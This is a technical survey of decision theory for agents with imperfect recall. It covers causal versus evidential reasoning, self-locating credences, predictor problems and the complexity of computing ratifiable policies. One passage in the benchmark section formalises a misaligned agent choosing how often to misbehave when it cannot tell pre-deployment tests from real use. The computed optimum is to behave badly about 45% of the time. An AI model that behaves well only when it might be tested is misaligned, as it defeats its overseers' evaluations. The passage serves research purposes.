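The proofs assume that the dependence function has no jumps. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be safe, so if it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the prediction, its choice doesn't matter, because the real agent won't drink. A CDT agent therefore prefers to drink.

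Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can prevent this if it meets two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of itself that has a positive chance of existing, and must think that its choice makes that copy more likely to act in the same way. Second, it must give no credence to situations that its policy makes impossible. The example depends on the jump. If the predictor instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and CDT with GT could endorse it.

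Independent randomisation is just as important. In another example, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two closed boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates the agent once and puts $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if the simulation took neither. If the real and simulated agents toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns an average of 50 cents and is the only ratifiable policy.

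If the agent's and the predictor's coins always match, as they might if the predictor copied a program's random seed along with its code, any box the agent takes will be empty, so it should take neither. Yet a CDT agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it prefers to pay for one. CDT favours taking a box whatever the agent expects to do.

An agent that can't randomise may, like the driver without a coin, have no ratifiable policy, or it may have only policies that guarantee a loss. A designer who wants to use CDT against predictors therefore has to give the agent a source of randomness and protect that source.

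### Could the agent be a prediction?

In all these methods, the agent supposes that it might be part of someone else's prediction. This is reasonable if the predictor runs simulations. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor almost certainly would run them, because otherwise an agent could defeat it by basing the choice on an internal process the predictor hadn't modelled.

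Neal makes a similar argument about people. Someone's choice may depend on whether an old memory comes to mind, or on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation, so a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail to be right 99.99% of the time. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and the person deciding couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate every human this accurately. But a program in an artificial environment would be easy to simulate, and an overseer or a trading partner might do so before dealing with it.

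Cooper and colleagues go further, suggesting that if something is bound to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself, even if it involves no simulation. Whether the agent identifies with something would then depend only on how that thing behaves.

Neal rejects this step. A predictor could beat chance by sorting people into categories and using statistics on how similar people chose. Someone thinking about the boxes can't be one of those statistics, so Neal thinks they should take both boxes, even when the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one. He would also recommend both if the predictor used a detailed but unconscious simulation, since a person knows they are conscious and so can't be the simulation. For Neal, the right choice depends on how the prediction is made, whereas GGT uses only the dependence function.

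Even if the predictor does simulate the agent, CDT may still favour taking both boxes if the agent cares only about itself. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, points out that a simulated agent that will cease to exist as soon as it chooses may not care what its real counterpart finds in the box. If so, only the real agent has anything at stake, and CDT favours taking both boxes by ½ × $1,000 = $500. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in an agent that can never be sure it isn't the real one. According to the forum post, the assumption that the simulated agent cares about its real counterpart may be a weak point, but a designer would want to build that concern in. The designer can do this easily by defining the payoff as what happens in the real world.

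Carlsmith's other examples are harder to answer. Two selfish copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma may not know which copy they are, but each benefits by defecting either way, so CDT still recommends that both defect. If one copy has a blue hat and the other a red one, each knows which it is. Carlsmith thinks they should still cooperate if their choices are closely enough correlated. Cooper and colleagues recognise the difficulty in a case where twins wear different-coloured shoes. For CDT to recommend the best policy, a twin who can see her own shoes must still give some credence to being the other twin. She must also keep valuing outcomes by what they are worth to her, even when she supposes she is making her sister's decision.

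Another reason to doubt that GGT describes beliefs is that it allows different credences in the same situation. In the second twins example, Dorothea's credence in being herself was 1/5. At the policy of always cooperating, the local model uses one simulation for each decision, so her credence is 1/3. Both credences are valid under GGT, and she cooperates in both cases. No fact about the twins could show that one is right and the other wrong, because a lower weight goes with a larger effect for each choice. In the car and Sleeping Beauty, by contrast, GT's credences came from counting actual decisions. GGT is better understood as a way of calculating the slope of the ex ante payoff, which is all a designer needs it for.

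### The evidential alternative

An EDT agent takes one box without needing to think that it might be a prediction, because it expects $750,000 from taking one box and $251,000 from taking both. This holds whether the predictor used a simulation or a table of statistics. If the agent compares whole policies, including randomised ones, it also finds the twins' best policy directly, leaves the wine alone, and takes neither box when its coin matches the simulation's.

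If the agent believes it may be in a simulation, it should combine EDT with GDH, as before. Suppose the 75% predictor either simulates the agent or fills the box at random, and the opaque box can hold at most $1,750. In advance, taking both boxes is worth $1,437.50 and taking one is worth $1,312.50. EDT with GDH gives the same two figures, so an agent using it takes both. EDT with GT gives too much weight to the possibility that the predictor runs a simulation. An agent using it values taking one box at about $1,458 and taking both at about $1,292, so it takes one.

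The version of EDT that was safe from Conitzer's bets treats a choice as evidence only about decisions made with identical information. A statistical predictor makes no such decision, so an agent using this version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. To take only one, the agent must also treat its choice as evidence about the predictor. That removes the restriction that protected it from the bets, unless it chooses a whole policy before it learns which situation it is in.

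The agent also needs to know how strong the evidence is. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each can cooperate by leaving in place a $1,000,000 payment to the other, or defect by replacing it with $1,000 for herself. Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if her choice moves her credence that Sue will cooperate by more than 0.0005 in either direction. Suppose Alice's knowledge of people like them is equivalent to having watched 2*a* others choose, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice then moves her credence by 1/(4*a* + 2), so under EDT she should cooperate if 2*a* is less than about a thousand. Neal thinks she should defect however small *a* is, since nothing she does can affect Sue's choice.

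This disagreement can also affect how the designer measures success. Cooper and colleagues calculate ex ante expected utility by conditioning on the policy, as an evidentialist would. If a predictor examines a program after the designer has written it, the program causes the prediction, so a causalist designer will also write one that takes one box. But if the prediction is based on something the choice of policy can't influence, such as a person's DNA at birth, a causalist who commits to a policy later will commit to taking both boxes.

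## Whether every credence rule has a partner, and doing without credences

Under GGT, Dorothea's credence in being herself could be 1/5 or 1/3 and she would still make the same choice, because a lower credence in a decision point is offset by a larger effect there. Almost any credence rule can lead to the right choices if it is paired with a decision theory that offsets it in a similar way.

### Correcting a credence rule through the stakes

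Let X be a credence rule, and let X(*h*) be the credence it gives to being at decision point *h*. Cooper and colleagues define the value of an action *a* under CDT for any such rule. It is the sum, over all the points where the agent might be, of

X(*h*) × V(*h*, *a*),

where V(*h*, *a*) is again the expected payoff of taking *a* at *h* and following the old policy afterwards. If X is GT, the gradient identity makes every ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. For any other rule, give each point the weight

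*w*(*h*) = GT(*h*) ÷ X(*h*)

and multiply the payoffs of all the actions at *h* by it. X(*h*) then cancels, which leaves the sum of GT(*h*) × V(*h*, *a*). An agent that uses X with these weights has exactly the same ratifiable policies as one that uses CDT with GT. (Cooper and colleagues assume that credences don't depend on payoffs, so changing the stakes doesn't disturb X.)

Take a CDT halfer in Sleeping Beauty who has credence 1/2 in the heads awakening and 1/4 in each tails awakening. GT gives each of them 1/3, so the weights are 2/3 after heads and 4/3 after tails. Hitchcock's waking bet wins about 10 on heads and loses about 10 on tails. With the weights, she values it at

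½ × ⅔ × 10 − 2 × ¼ × 4/3 × 10 = −10/3,

which is the thirder's figure, and she refuses it.

The same correction works for the absentminded driver. At the best policy, *p* = 2/3, a halfer who splits credence evenly has credence 2/3 in the first exit and 1/3 in the second. GT gives 3/5 and 2/5, and dividing these by the halfer's credences gives weights of 0.9 and 1.2. Leaving is then worth ⅓ × 1.2 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is worth ⅔ × 0.9 × 2 + ⅓ × 1.2 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the policy.

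X must give positive credence to every point the agent can visit. A driver who is certain at every exit that it is the first gives the second exit zero credence, and no weight can make that credence positive. Under CDT, this driver compares 0 for leaving with 4 − 3*p* for continuing, so they always continue and end up at the motel. X can also give credence to points that the policy never reaches, because GT gives them zero and so their weight is zero.

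This shows that nearly every credence rule has a partner, but the partner adds nothing to GT. To find the weights, the agent must first work out the GT credences, and the weights then cancel out its own credences. It also has to find new weights for each policy it tests. Even an absurd rule has a partner. For example, if Beauty has credence 0.98 in heads and 0.01 in each tails awakening, weights of about 0.34 for heads and 33.3 for each tails awakening make her bet like a thirder. But her only reason to value money about a hundred times as much after tails is to reproduce GT's answer.

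In the two matched pairings, which Tewolde and colleagues treat as the basis of natural equilibrium concepts, each half makes sense without the other. GT counts visits whatever decision theory the agent uses, and CDT considers the effects of one act whatever the agent's credences. EDT with GDH counts both tails bets because Beauty's choices are correlated, and it never uses a GT credence. It also rejects some bad policies that CDT with GT allows, such as "always C" in the three-action tree. A reweighted rule can't reject them, because it has the same ratifiable policies as GT.

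### Responsibility for one's copies

The weights are artificial, but an agent can have a more familiar reason to scale its stakes. If several copies are bound to make the same choice, each has to decide how much of the joint result to count as its own. In the 2012 report *Anthropics*, Armstrong argued that debates about self-location overemphasize probabilities and overlook questions like whether copies see their actions as linked.

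Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can take responsibility for both purchases after tails, or only for one. Her highest price then depends on her credence as well:

| Credence in heads | Counts one purchase after tails | Counts both purchases after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67p | 80p |
| 1/2 | 50p | 67p |

If she pays up to 67p, an observer can't tell whether she is a thirder who counts one purchase or a halfer who counts both.

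An EDT thirder can count a single purchase by accepting that the choices are linked but taking credit for only an equal share of the result. This gives the right answer for the coupon but not for the absentminded driver. Home and the motel both follow two visits, so dividing by the number of visits halves both payoffs and leaves the driver's preferred policy at 0.53. To get the right policy, the driver would also have to multiply by the expected number of visits, 1 + *b*, which changes with the policy. Dividing credit is therefore enough only when the agent's choice doesn't affect the expected number of visits.

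### Anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) leaves out the disputed credences. It uses three principles to derive decisions from the agent's values, the fact that the copies are identical, and the probabilities an outsider would give to the coin's outcomes.

The first is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. On Sunday, a Beauty who cares only about raising money for some cause can work out that buying the coupon at price *x* is worth

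½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − (3/2)*x*.

She therefore wants her later selves to buy it for anything less than £2/3.

Some versions of the problem have no Sunday on which Beauty could plan. Instead, a machine creates one person after heads, or two identical people in separate rooms after tails. For these cases, Armstrong adds the principle that the history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. Suppose Beauty had forgotten everything before Monday and someone offered to restore her memories, for a price, while she decided. Armstrong thinks she shouldn't pay, since the memories wouldn't help her decide. The newly created people should therefore choose as they would if an earlier Beauty had planned for them.

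The third principle is that agents should make the same decision in any two situations with the same possible combinations of choices and the same payoffs for everyone. Armstrong needs this principle only for selfish agents, and admits that a causal decision theorist could object to it because it seems to assume evidential reasoning. Anthropic decision theory is therefore neutral about credences but not about decision theory. Armstrong argues in the principle's defence that even selfish agents would want everyone to follow it, as a kind of deal.

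### What the agent values

The coupon's value also depends on whether Beauty cares about her other selves. If she cares about the total welfare of all her copies, she should pay up to 67p, as she would for a cause. If she cares about their average welfare, the two purchases after tails count as one, so buying is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* and she should pay at most 50p.

Selfishness can be physical or psychological. In the version with newly created people, call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, each equally likely to be the one who exists after heads. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself, so she doesn't care about Snow White's loss after heads. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about whichever of the two exists after heads, because that person has the same mind. Neither kind of Beauty cares about the other person after tails, when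 both exist.

| What she values | Worth of buying at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, or the copies' total welfare | 1 − (3/2)*x* | 67p |
| The copies' average welfare | ½ − *x* | 50p |
| Herself, physically | ½ − ¾*x* | 67p |
| Herself, psychologically | ½ − *x* | 50p |

Physical selfishness gives half the value of total welfare at every price, so the highest price worth paying is the same for both. But the two would carry different weight in an agent with a mixture of values. Armstrong takes the ambiguity as a sign that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have a reason to do so.

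Average welfare also depends on who is counted. If Beauty includes *N* other people, her highest price becomes (2 + 2*N*)/(4 + 3*N*). That is 50p when *N* is 0, about 65p when *N* is 10, and nearly 67p when *N* is very large. Self-sampling has a similar problem, because its credences depend on the choice of reference class.

An agent's values can even look like a fear of extinction. Suppose an event that would ensure humanity's survival has probability 1/2 and would make the total number of people who ever live ten times larger. Another event, unrelated to survival, also has probability 1/2. Someone who maximises average welfare should value a coupon that pays £1 on the unrelated event 5.5 times as much as one that pays £1 on survival, because £1 raises the average more when the population is small, and the survival coupon pays only when it is large. To an observer, this person seems to think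 survival unlikely, although they agree that it has probability 1/2.

In Nick Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher problem, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics gives no reason to favour either. Suppose there is one philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion identical ones in the large. Under GT, each philosopher is almost certain that the universe is large. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher (of the psychological kind) should bet at even odds, while one who cares about everyone's total welfare should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong thinks this extreme bet is no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

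A designer therefore has to specify how payoffs from different visits combine, as well as a credence rule and a decision rule. In the car, a policy of handing back the wheel was worthwhile only if *g* > 2*L*, because a careless driver's two losses added up. If the company cares instead about the average result per emergency in each car, the condition is *g* > *L*. CDT with halving uses that threshold, but this is no reason to adopt it, because the designer can put the new values into the payoffs, so that each of a careless driver's emergencies counts as a loss of *L*/2. Under CDT with GT, handing back the wheel then has a value of ⅓*g* − ⅔ × *L*/2, which is positive when *g* > *L*. EDT with GDH gives the same condition.

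### Agents that are not identical

Armstrong extends the theory to agents that aren't exact copies by asking what they could believe about each other. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices they could make, and it is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because two players who believe it both cooperate. If they instead believe they will choose differently, each expects to do best by defecting, so both defect and the belief turns out false.

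An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility on that assumption. But there may be several such linkings, some better for one agent and some for the other. Armstrong sets aside the problem of dividing the gains fairly, so he presents this part of the theory as a practical proposal rather than an account of ideal rationality.

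### Choosing the policy directly

Armstrong calls anthropic decision theory the self-locating version of two more general theories. Under updateless decision theory, an agent uses the probabilities it had before making any observations to find the best policy, then does what that policy prescribes for its current observation. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a computation. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that everything running the same computation will produce the same output.

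Yudkowsky, in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, applies the updateless approach to the problem. The driver maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², just as when planning in the bar, and gets *p* = 2/3. This requires neither credences about which exit this is nor a test for ratifiability. Yudkowsky finds it strange that the reasonable answer should differ from the best policy, or require separate reasoning to reach, and counts the theory's simplicity in its favour.

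Direct choice also avoids the bad fixed points that CDT with GT allows, such as "always Right" in Three Awakenings. Jessica Taylor's 2016 forum post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* describes this relation for agents that act only on their current observation. Every updateless policy is compatible with CDT and GT (which the post calls SIA, for the self-indication assumption), but some policies compatible with CDT and GT are not updateless.

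Functional decision theory also treats predictors differently from the simulation models in the previous section. As Cooper and colleagues explain, an agent in a simulation model can influence either its real choice or the prediction, depending on where it is. In functional decision theory and its relatives, one choice influences both at once, so the agent doesn't need a credence about which one it is influencing.

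### Commitment in games with opponents

A policy that is best in advance may prescribe foolish behaviour at information sets it never reaches. This matters in a game with opponents, because a player might rely on a threat they would never carry out. The usual remedy is sequential equilibrium, which requires each player to act well at every information set, even those nobody expects to reach. Halpern and Pass adapt it to players who forget but choose their strategies in advance.

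They replace the probability of being at a decision point with the probability of reaching it, given that the player reaches the information set. For the driver with the 2/3 policy, these probabilities are 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second. They can add up to more than 1, here 5/3, because the driver can reach both exits. The driver evaluates a policy from the first point at which each course of events enters the information set, as in Halpern's earlier reply to the paradox, and so keeps the 2/3 policy.

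Halpern and Pass also restrict which changes of plan a player may consider. An example is the earlier game, in which a player sees how a fair coin lands and can either stop and take 2, or go on, forget the result and guess it. In Piccione and Rubinstein's original version, a correct guess earns 3 after left and 4 after right, and a wrong guess loses 6 after left and 2 after right. The best plan is to stop after left, and to go on after right and guess "right", which is worth 3 on average.

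Once the coin has landed left, the player would prefer to continue and guess "left", for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Halpern and Pass don't allow this change, because the same guess would also apply if the coin had landed right. A player who changes plans at one information set may also change the plan at a later set only if every point in the later set comes after the earlier set.

This restriction alone is too strong, because it also keeps the player from leaving the plan of going on after left, guessing "left", and stopping after right, which is worth only 2.5. They therefore let the player revise choices at several information sets together. By revising the choices after left and after right at once, the player can also change the guess and reach the better plan.

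An equilibrium of this kind exists in every finite game, including the one in which the driver flees the policeman. But the players may have to choose at random between whole policies before the game and remember the result. For example, the driver could toss a coin to choose between "always leave" and "always continue".

Halpern and Pass also explain why the driver seemed to want to change the plan on the road. Suppose the driver has a tiny chance of getting to reconsider at each exit, and remembers any new plan. As this chance approaches zero, the best complete plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at an ordinary exit and 1/3 after reconsidering. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver also wanted to switch to 1/3, which is the correct answer for this game rather than the original one. The GT credences of 3/5 and 2/5 appear in the new game as ordinary conditional probabilities, because a chance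 to reconsider that is equally likely at every exit comes up more often at the exits the driver reaches more often.

### Extortion that comes too late

Conitzer objects that functional decision theory goes much further than ordinary commitment. In one example, an entity that predicts your actions perfectly gives you $100 if it believes you would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone, equivalent to losing $1,000. You learn about this game only after the entity has decided not to pay. Conitzer argues that under functional decision theory you should cause the disaster anyway, which he considers unacceptable.

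A defender can reply that someone who would cause the disaster never ends up in this position, because a perfect predictor would have paid them. This reply depends heavily on the predictor being perfect. If it misjudges people of either kind with probability *e*, being willing to cause the disaster is worth 100(1 − *e*) − 1,000*e*, and being unwilling is worth 100*e*. Willingness is then better only if *e* is below 1/12, and even then some willing people are misjudged and cause the disaster without having been paid.

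The objection also depends on the agent's values. If the designer also counts the entity's loss of $100, successful extortion gains nothing in total and the threat isn't worth making. But the objection remains for a purely selfish agent and a sufficiently accurate predictor, and a designer who doesn't want this behaviour has to rule it out. The objection doesn't count against choosing the driver's policy directly, since at 2/3 neither action looks like a mistake at the exit.

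Conitzer objects to agents that act as if bound by commitments they never made, but not to a designer who commits an algorithm to a policy.

### Which moment counts as "in advance"

The driver's bar is an obvious standpoint for judging the policy, but other problems have several candidates. In the guessing game, the best plan as judged before the coin lands is worth 3. Someone who chooses after seeing the coin land left would pick a different plan, which is worth 2.5 from the earlier standpoint. Armstrong's newly created people have no earlier moment, so anyone applying the theory has to imagine one.

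The causal version of ex ante utility depends on the moment from which it is calculated, even when nobody learns anything. The causalist who took both boxes because the prediction came from their DNA would take only one if they imagined choosing before birth, when their genes were not yet settled. Cooper and colleagues note that conditioning on the policy, as they do, gives the same result as the causal calculation from a moment early enough for the choice to cause everything that depends on it.

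A designer has a simpler answer, which is to use the information they have when they fix the program. This works as long as the designer chooses the policy. An agent that has to work out its own updateless policy in a situation nobody foresaw has no such moment, so it must decide which parts of its knowledge to ignore.

### The case for keeping beliefs separate

Conitzer considers the suggestion that designers should stop giving agents beliefs about their location and just look for the most effective policies. He replies that in sufficiently complex environments it can help enormously to treat forming beliefs and making decisions as separate tasks. AI researchers already have good tools for each task, such as Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. He expects these tools to extend to self-locating beliefs, although both the representations and the algorithms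 would need further work.

With only twenty yes-or-no sensor readings, the forgetful car could face more than a million different inputs, and a complete policy has to cover all of them. A separate belief module could instead combine the readings into a probability that the driver is careful. The parts of the system that decide when to return the wheel and how loudly to sound an alarm could both use that probability.

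Choosing a policy directly also uses probabilities, so the same tools can still model drivers and roads. But the agent then has to consider how its choice for one input affects the payoff across the whole tree, whereas an agent with beliefs can concentrate on the situations its present input allows. With CDT and GT, this narrower focus is sure to lead to the best policy only when the payoffs are additive.

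Separate modules also have to stay matched. If an engineer replaces a GDH belief module with a GT one but keeps the EDT decision module, the car will start counting a careless driver's second emergency twice, even though each module works as intended.

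## Computing and learning a policy

A designer can either choose a policy directly, which requires finding the best one, or give the agent credences and a decision rule, which requires finding a good ratifiable policy. Either task takes a line of algebra for the absentminded driver. Both need a computer for larger trees, and no fast method is known for some of the problems that arise.

### From a tree to a polynomial

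Each path through a decision tree adds its payoff, multiplied by the probabilities along the path, to the ex ante expected utility, so the total is a polynomial in the action probabilities. If a path passes through an information set three times and the agent takes the same action each time, that action's probability appears cubed.

Tewolde and colleagues show that the translation also works in reverse, so that any polynomial can be turned into a tree. Their 2026 paper uses the example

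2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*,

where each variable is the probability of going left at one information set. A chance node picks one of the two terms with equal probability. For the first term, the agent decides twice at *x* and once at *y*, and receives 4 if it goes left every time. For the second, it decides once each at *x*, *y* and *z*, and loses 6 if it goes left every time. All other outcomes pay nothing. A method that could solve every forgetful agent's problem could therefore maximise any polynomial of this kind.

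### Why the best policy is hard to find

Suppose an agent knows which of *n* people are friends with each other. It names one person, forgets the choice, and names a person again. It wins 1 if it named two different people who are friends, and nothing otherwise. This game's tree has one information set and only two decisions in a row. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved a theorem in 1965 which implies that the best policy is to choose at random from the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else. If that group has *k* members, the agent wins with probability 1 − 1/*k*. Calculating the value of the best policy is therefore at least as hard as finding *k*, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

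NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers think none exists.

Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful agent has a policy worth at least some target *t*, even if the tree has one information set and a depth of three. The problem is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, for trees with a depth of four and two actions per information set. With perfect recall, a single agent can find its best policy in polynomial time.

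Approximating the best value is also hard. For any chosen ε > 0, an efficient approximation scheme would approximate the best value with an error of at most ε times the range between the best and worst values, in time polynomial in the size of the tree and 1/ε. In the friendship example, groups of *k* and *k* + 1 people give values that differ by 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so such a scheme could distinguish them and find the largest group. Tewolde and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists unless NP = ZPP, where ZPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can always answer correctly in polynomial time on average.

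These results rest only on NP-hardness, not on any assumption about exactly how slow the best algorithm must be. They concern the worst case, so many of the trees a designer works with may be much easier to solve.

### Settling for a ratifiable policy

A policy that is ratifiable under CDT with GT only has to pass a test on slopes, which makes one easier to find. The relevant complexity classes contain search problems that always have a solution:

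| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| PPAD | Problems whose solution must exist by a fixed-point argument, such as finding a Nash equilibrium |
| PLS | Problems of finding a solution that no small change improves, among finitely many candidates |
| CLS | The continuous version of PLS, such as following a slope until it gives no reason to move |

CLS is the overlap of the other two classes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an approximately ratifiable policy under CDT with GT is CLS-complete in games where the positive visit frequencies have a known lower bound. The problem is CLS-hard even in games with one information set, no chance nodes and a depth of five.

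The lower bound matters because the agent's values are slopes divided by a visit frequency. If the agent visits an information set once in a million runs, an error of a millionth in the slope becomes an error of 1 in the value. In their 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by measuring the ex ante utility gained from a change, to which a rarely visited set contributes little.

The hardness also depends on the accuracy required. The CLS result applies when many correct digits are needed. If a tolerance of 0.001 is enough, for example, the running time can be allowed to grow with 1/ε, and a polynomial-time method then exists, according to the same paper. For EDT with GDH, the problem is PLS-complete if the number of actions per information set is bounded, and it can again be solved in polynomial time at modest accuracy. Without that bound, it can be as hard as finding the optimum,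 as in the friendship example, where the agent has one information set and *n* actions.

A fast method for finding a ratifiable policy may still return a bad one. Deciding whether some ratifiable policy is worth at least *t* is NP-hard under both pairings. The best policy is always ratifiable, so this is the same problem as deciding whether any policy at all is worth at least *t*.

### Several players

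When there are opponents, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Tewolde and colleagues give an example by adding a goalkeeper to the forgetful footballer's penalty. If the footballer favours one side, the goalkeeper dives that way. If the footballer picks each side with equal probability at both decisions, the two decisions conflict half the time, and the footballer would do better to pick one side and stick to it.

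Deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has a Nash equilibrium, even approximately, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that no reply defeats?", and researchers believe it is larger than NP. Deciding whether an equilibrium based on EDT exists is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Equilibria based on CDT always exist, and finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a game without forgetting.

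Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT might therefore suit agents with limited computing power. It might, but its equilibria are easier to find because they meet weaker conditions, and they can be bad for the agent. In the example of the driver fleeing the policeman, there is a CDT equilibrium in which he catches her every time.

### Climbing the slope

Projected gradient ascent is the simplest method for finding a ratifiable policy. It starts from some policy, calculates the slope for each action probability, and takes a small step uphill. If the step gives an invalid policy, such as one with a probability above 1, the algorithm moves to the nearest valid one. It repeats this until the policy stops changing. Tewolde and colleagues point out that one pass down the tree and one pass back up give all the slopes, so each step takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

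In Three Awakenings, Beauty presses Right with probability *r* each time, and the slope is 300 − 2400*r* + 2400*r*². Suppose each step changes *r* by the slope divided by 2,000. Here are the first steps from two starting points:

| Step | *r*, starting at 0.5 | Worth | *r*, starting at 0.9 | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 150 | 0.900 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 192 | 0.942 | 86 |
| 2 | 0.227 | 216 | 1 (cut back from 1.026) | 100 |
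| 3 | 0.166 | 220 | 1 | 100 |

The algorithm approaches the best policy, 0.146, when it starts from 0.5. It ends at "always Right" when it starts from 0.9 or any other value above 0.854, so about one random start in seven fails. A designer can easily fix this by trying several starts, but that is less reliable when few starts lead to the best policy or the tree has many information sets.

The range of starting points from which gradient ascent reaches the best policy can be arbitrarily small. Tewolde and colleagues give the family (*x*^*k* − ε)²/ε as one example. With ε = 0.1 and *k* = 10, *x* = 1 is worth 8.1 and *x* = 0 is worth 0.1, but gradient ascent leads to *x* = 0 from every start below 0.79.

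### Regret matching

The same 2026 paper tests a family of algorithms called regret matching, which researchers previously used mainly for two-player games such as poker. The algorithm keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is the action's slope minus the average slope under the policy. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. A variant called RM+ resets negative totals to zero after every step.

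RM+ doesn't require choosing a step size. In Three Awakenings, it moves *r* from 0.5 to 0, then to 0.67, 0.42 and 0.12. It overshoots badly at first, but as the regret totals grow, each new regret changes their proportions less and the policy settles down.

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that RM+ reaches an approximately ratifiable policy in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁴, if its totals start at suitable values. Plain regret matching can need exponentially many steps, even for two players with identical interests. An action's total can sink so far below zero that the algorithm takes a very long time to try the action again after it becomes the best one.

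Regret matching's large early steps can carry it past a poor local peak where gradient ascent would stop, but they can also make it miss the best policy. For example, 16*x*²(1 − *x*)² is highest at *x* = 1/2, but from almost any start, regret matching jumps to 0 or 1 on its first step. The payoff and its slope are both zero at those points, so it stays there. Gradient ascent finds the peak if it starts close enough.

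### Measurements on 61 problems

Tewolde and colleagues compared these methods on 61 trees with between 86 and about 23 million nodes. The trees come from three families.

In the simulation family, a tester may run an agent several times before deploying it, and the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. In a simple case, a misaligned agent gets 10 for bad behaviour once deployed and 1 for good behaviour, but nothing if it behaves badly in a test. There are at most two tests. If each goes ahead with probability 4/5, and the agent behaves well with probability *g* at every decision, its expected payoff is

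(1/5 + (4/25)*g* + (16/25)*g*²) × (10 − 9*g*).

The agent's best policy is *g* = 0.55, worth 2.43. "Always behave badly" is also ratifiable and is worth 2.

The second family resembles the game Battleship. An agent searches a network for groups of suitable people, such as blood donors. To protect privacy, it forgets everyone it finds unsuitable, so it may check the same person again. The third family consists of random trees with payoffs between 0 and 1.

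The researchers ran the gradient methods from 12 random starts on each tree and reported the median. Most runs had a four-hour limit. They also used Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes, and AMSGrad, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes.

| Method | Finished within the limits | Found the best value of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
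| Projected gradient ascent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 71% |
| RM+ | 90% | 71% |

AMSGrad finished most often, but the researchers tried 27 settings for it on each tree and kept the fastest. Regret matching has no settings to tune, and its variant RM+ still had the best average rank for speed. On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes, AMSGrad 21 and gradient ascent 45, and all three found policies of equal value.

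Gurobi finished only on the smaller trees. On the simulation and search problems it solved, the slope-based methods found equally good policies, usually in seconds. They did worse on random trees. On one with 42,000 nodes, the best policy Gurobi found before running out of time was worth 0.69, compared with 0.65 for regret matching and 0.55 for gradient ascent. A designer can therefore expect the slope-based methods to find a ratifiable policy even in very large trees, and often a good one, but usually can't check how much better the best policy is.

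### Learning against predictors

All these algorithms need the whole tree. A reinforcement learner instead learns from experience which actions lead to high rewards. A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each action, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners when the rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, the predictor fills that box with probability *p*. Taking only the opaque box then yields 10*p* on average, and taking both yields 10*p* + 5. The agent always finds that taking both is better by 5, so it learns to take both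 and gets 5, although always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

They prove that the policy a value-based learner settles on must be ratifiable, provided the learner explores enough and its estimates become accurate. In this respect the learner resembles a CDT agent. But its choice depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor foresees each action, including exploratory ones, taking one box pays 10 and taking both pays 5, so the learner takes one box, as EDT recommends.

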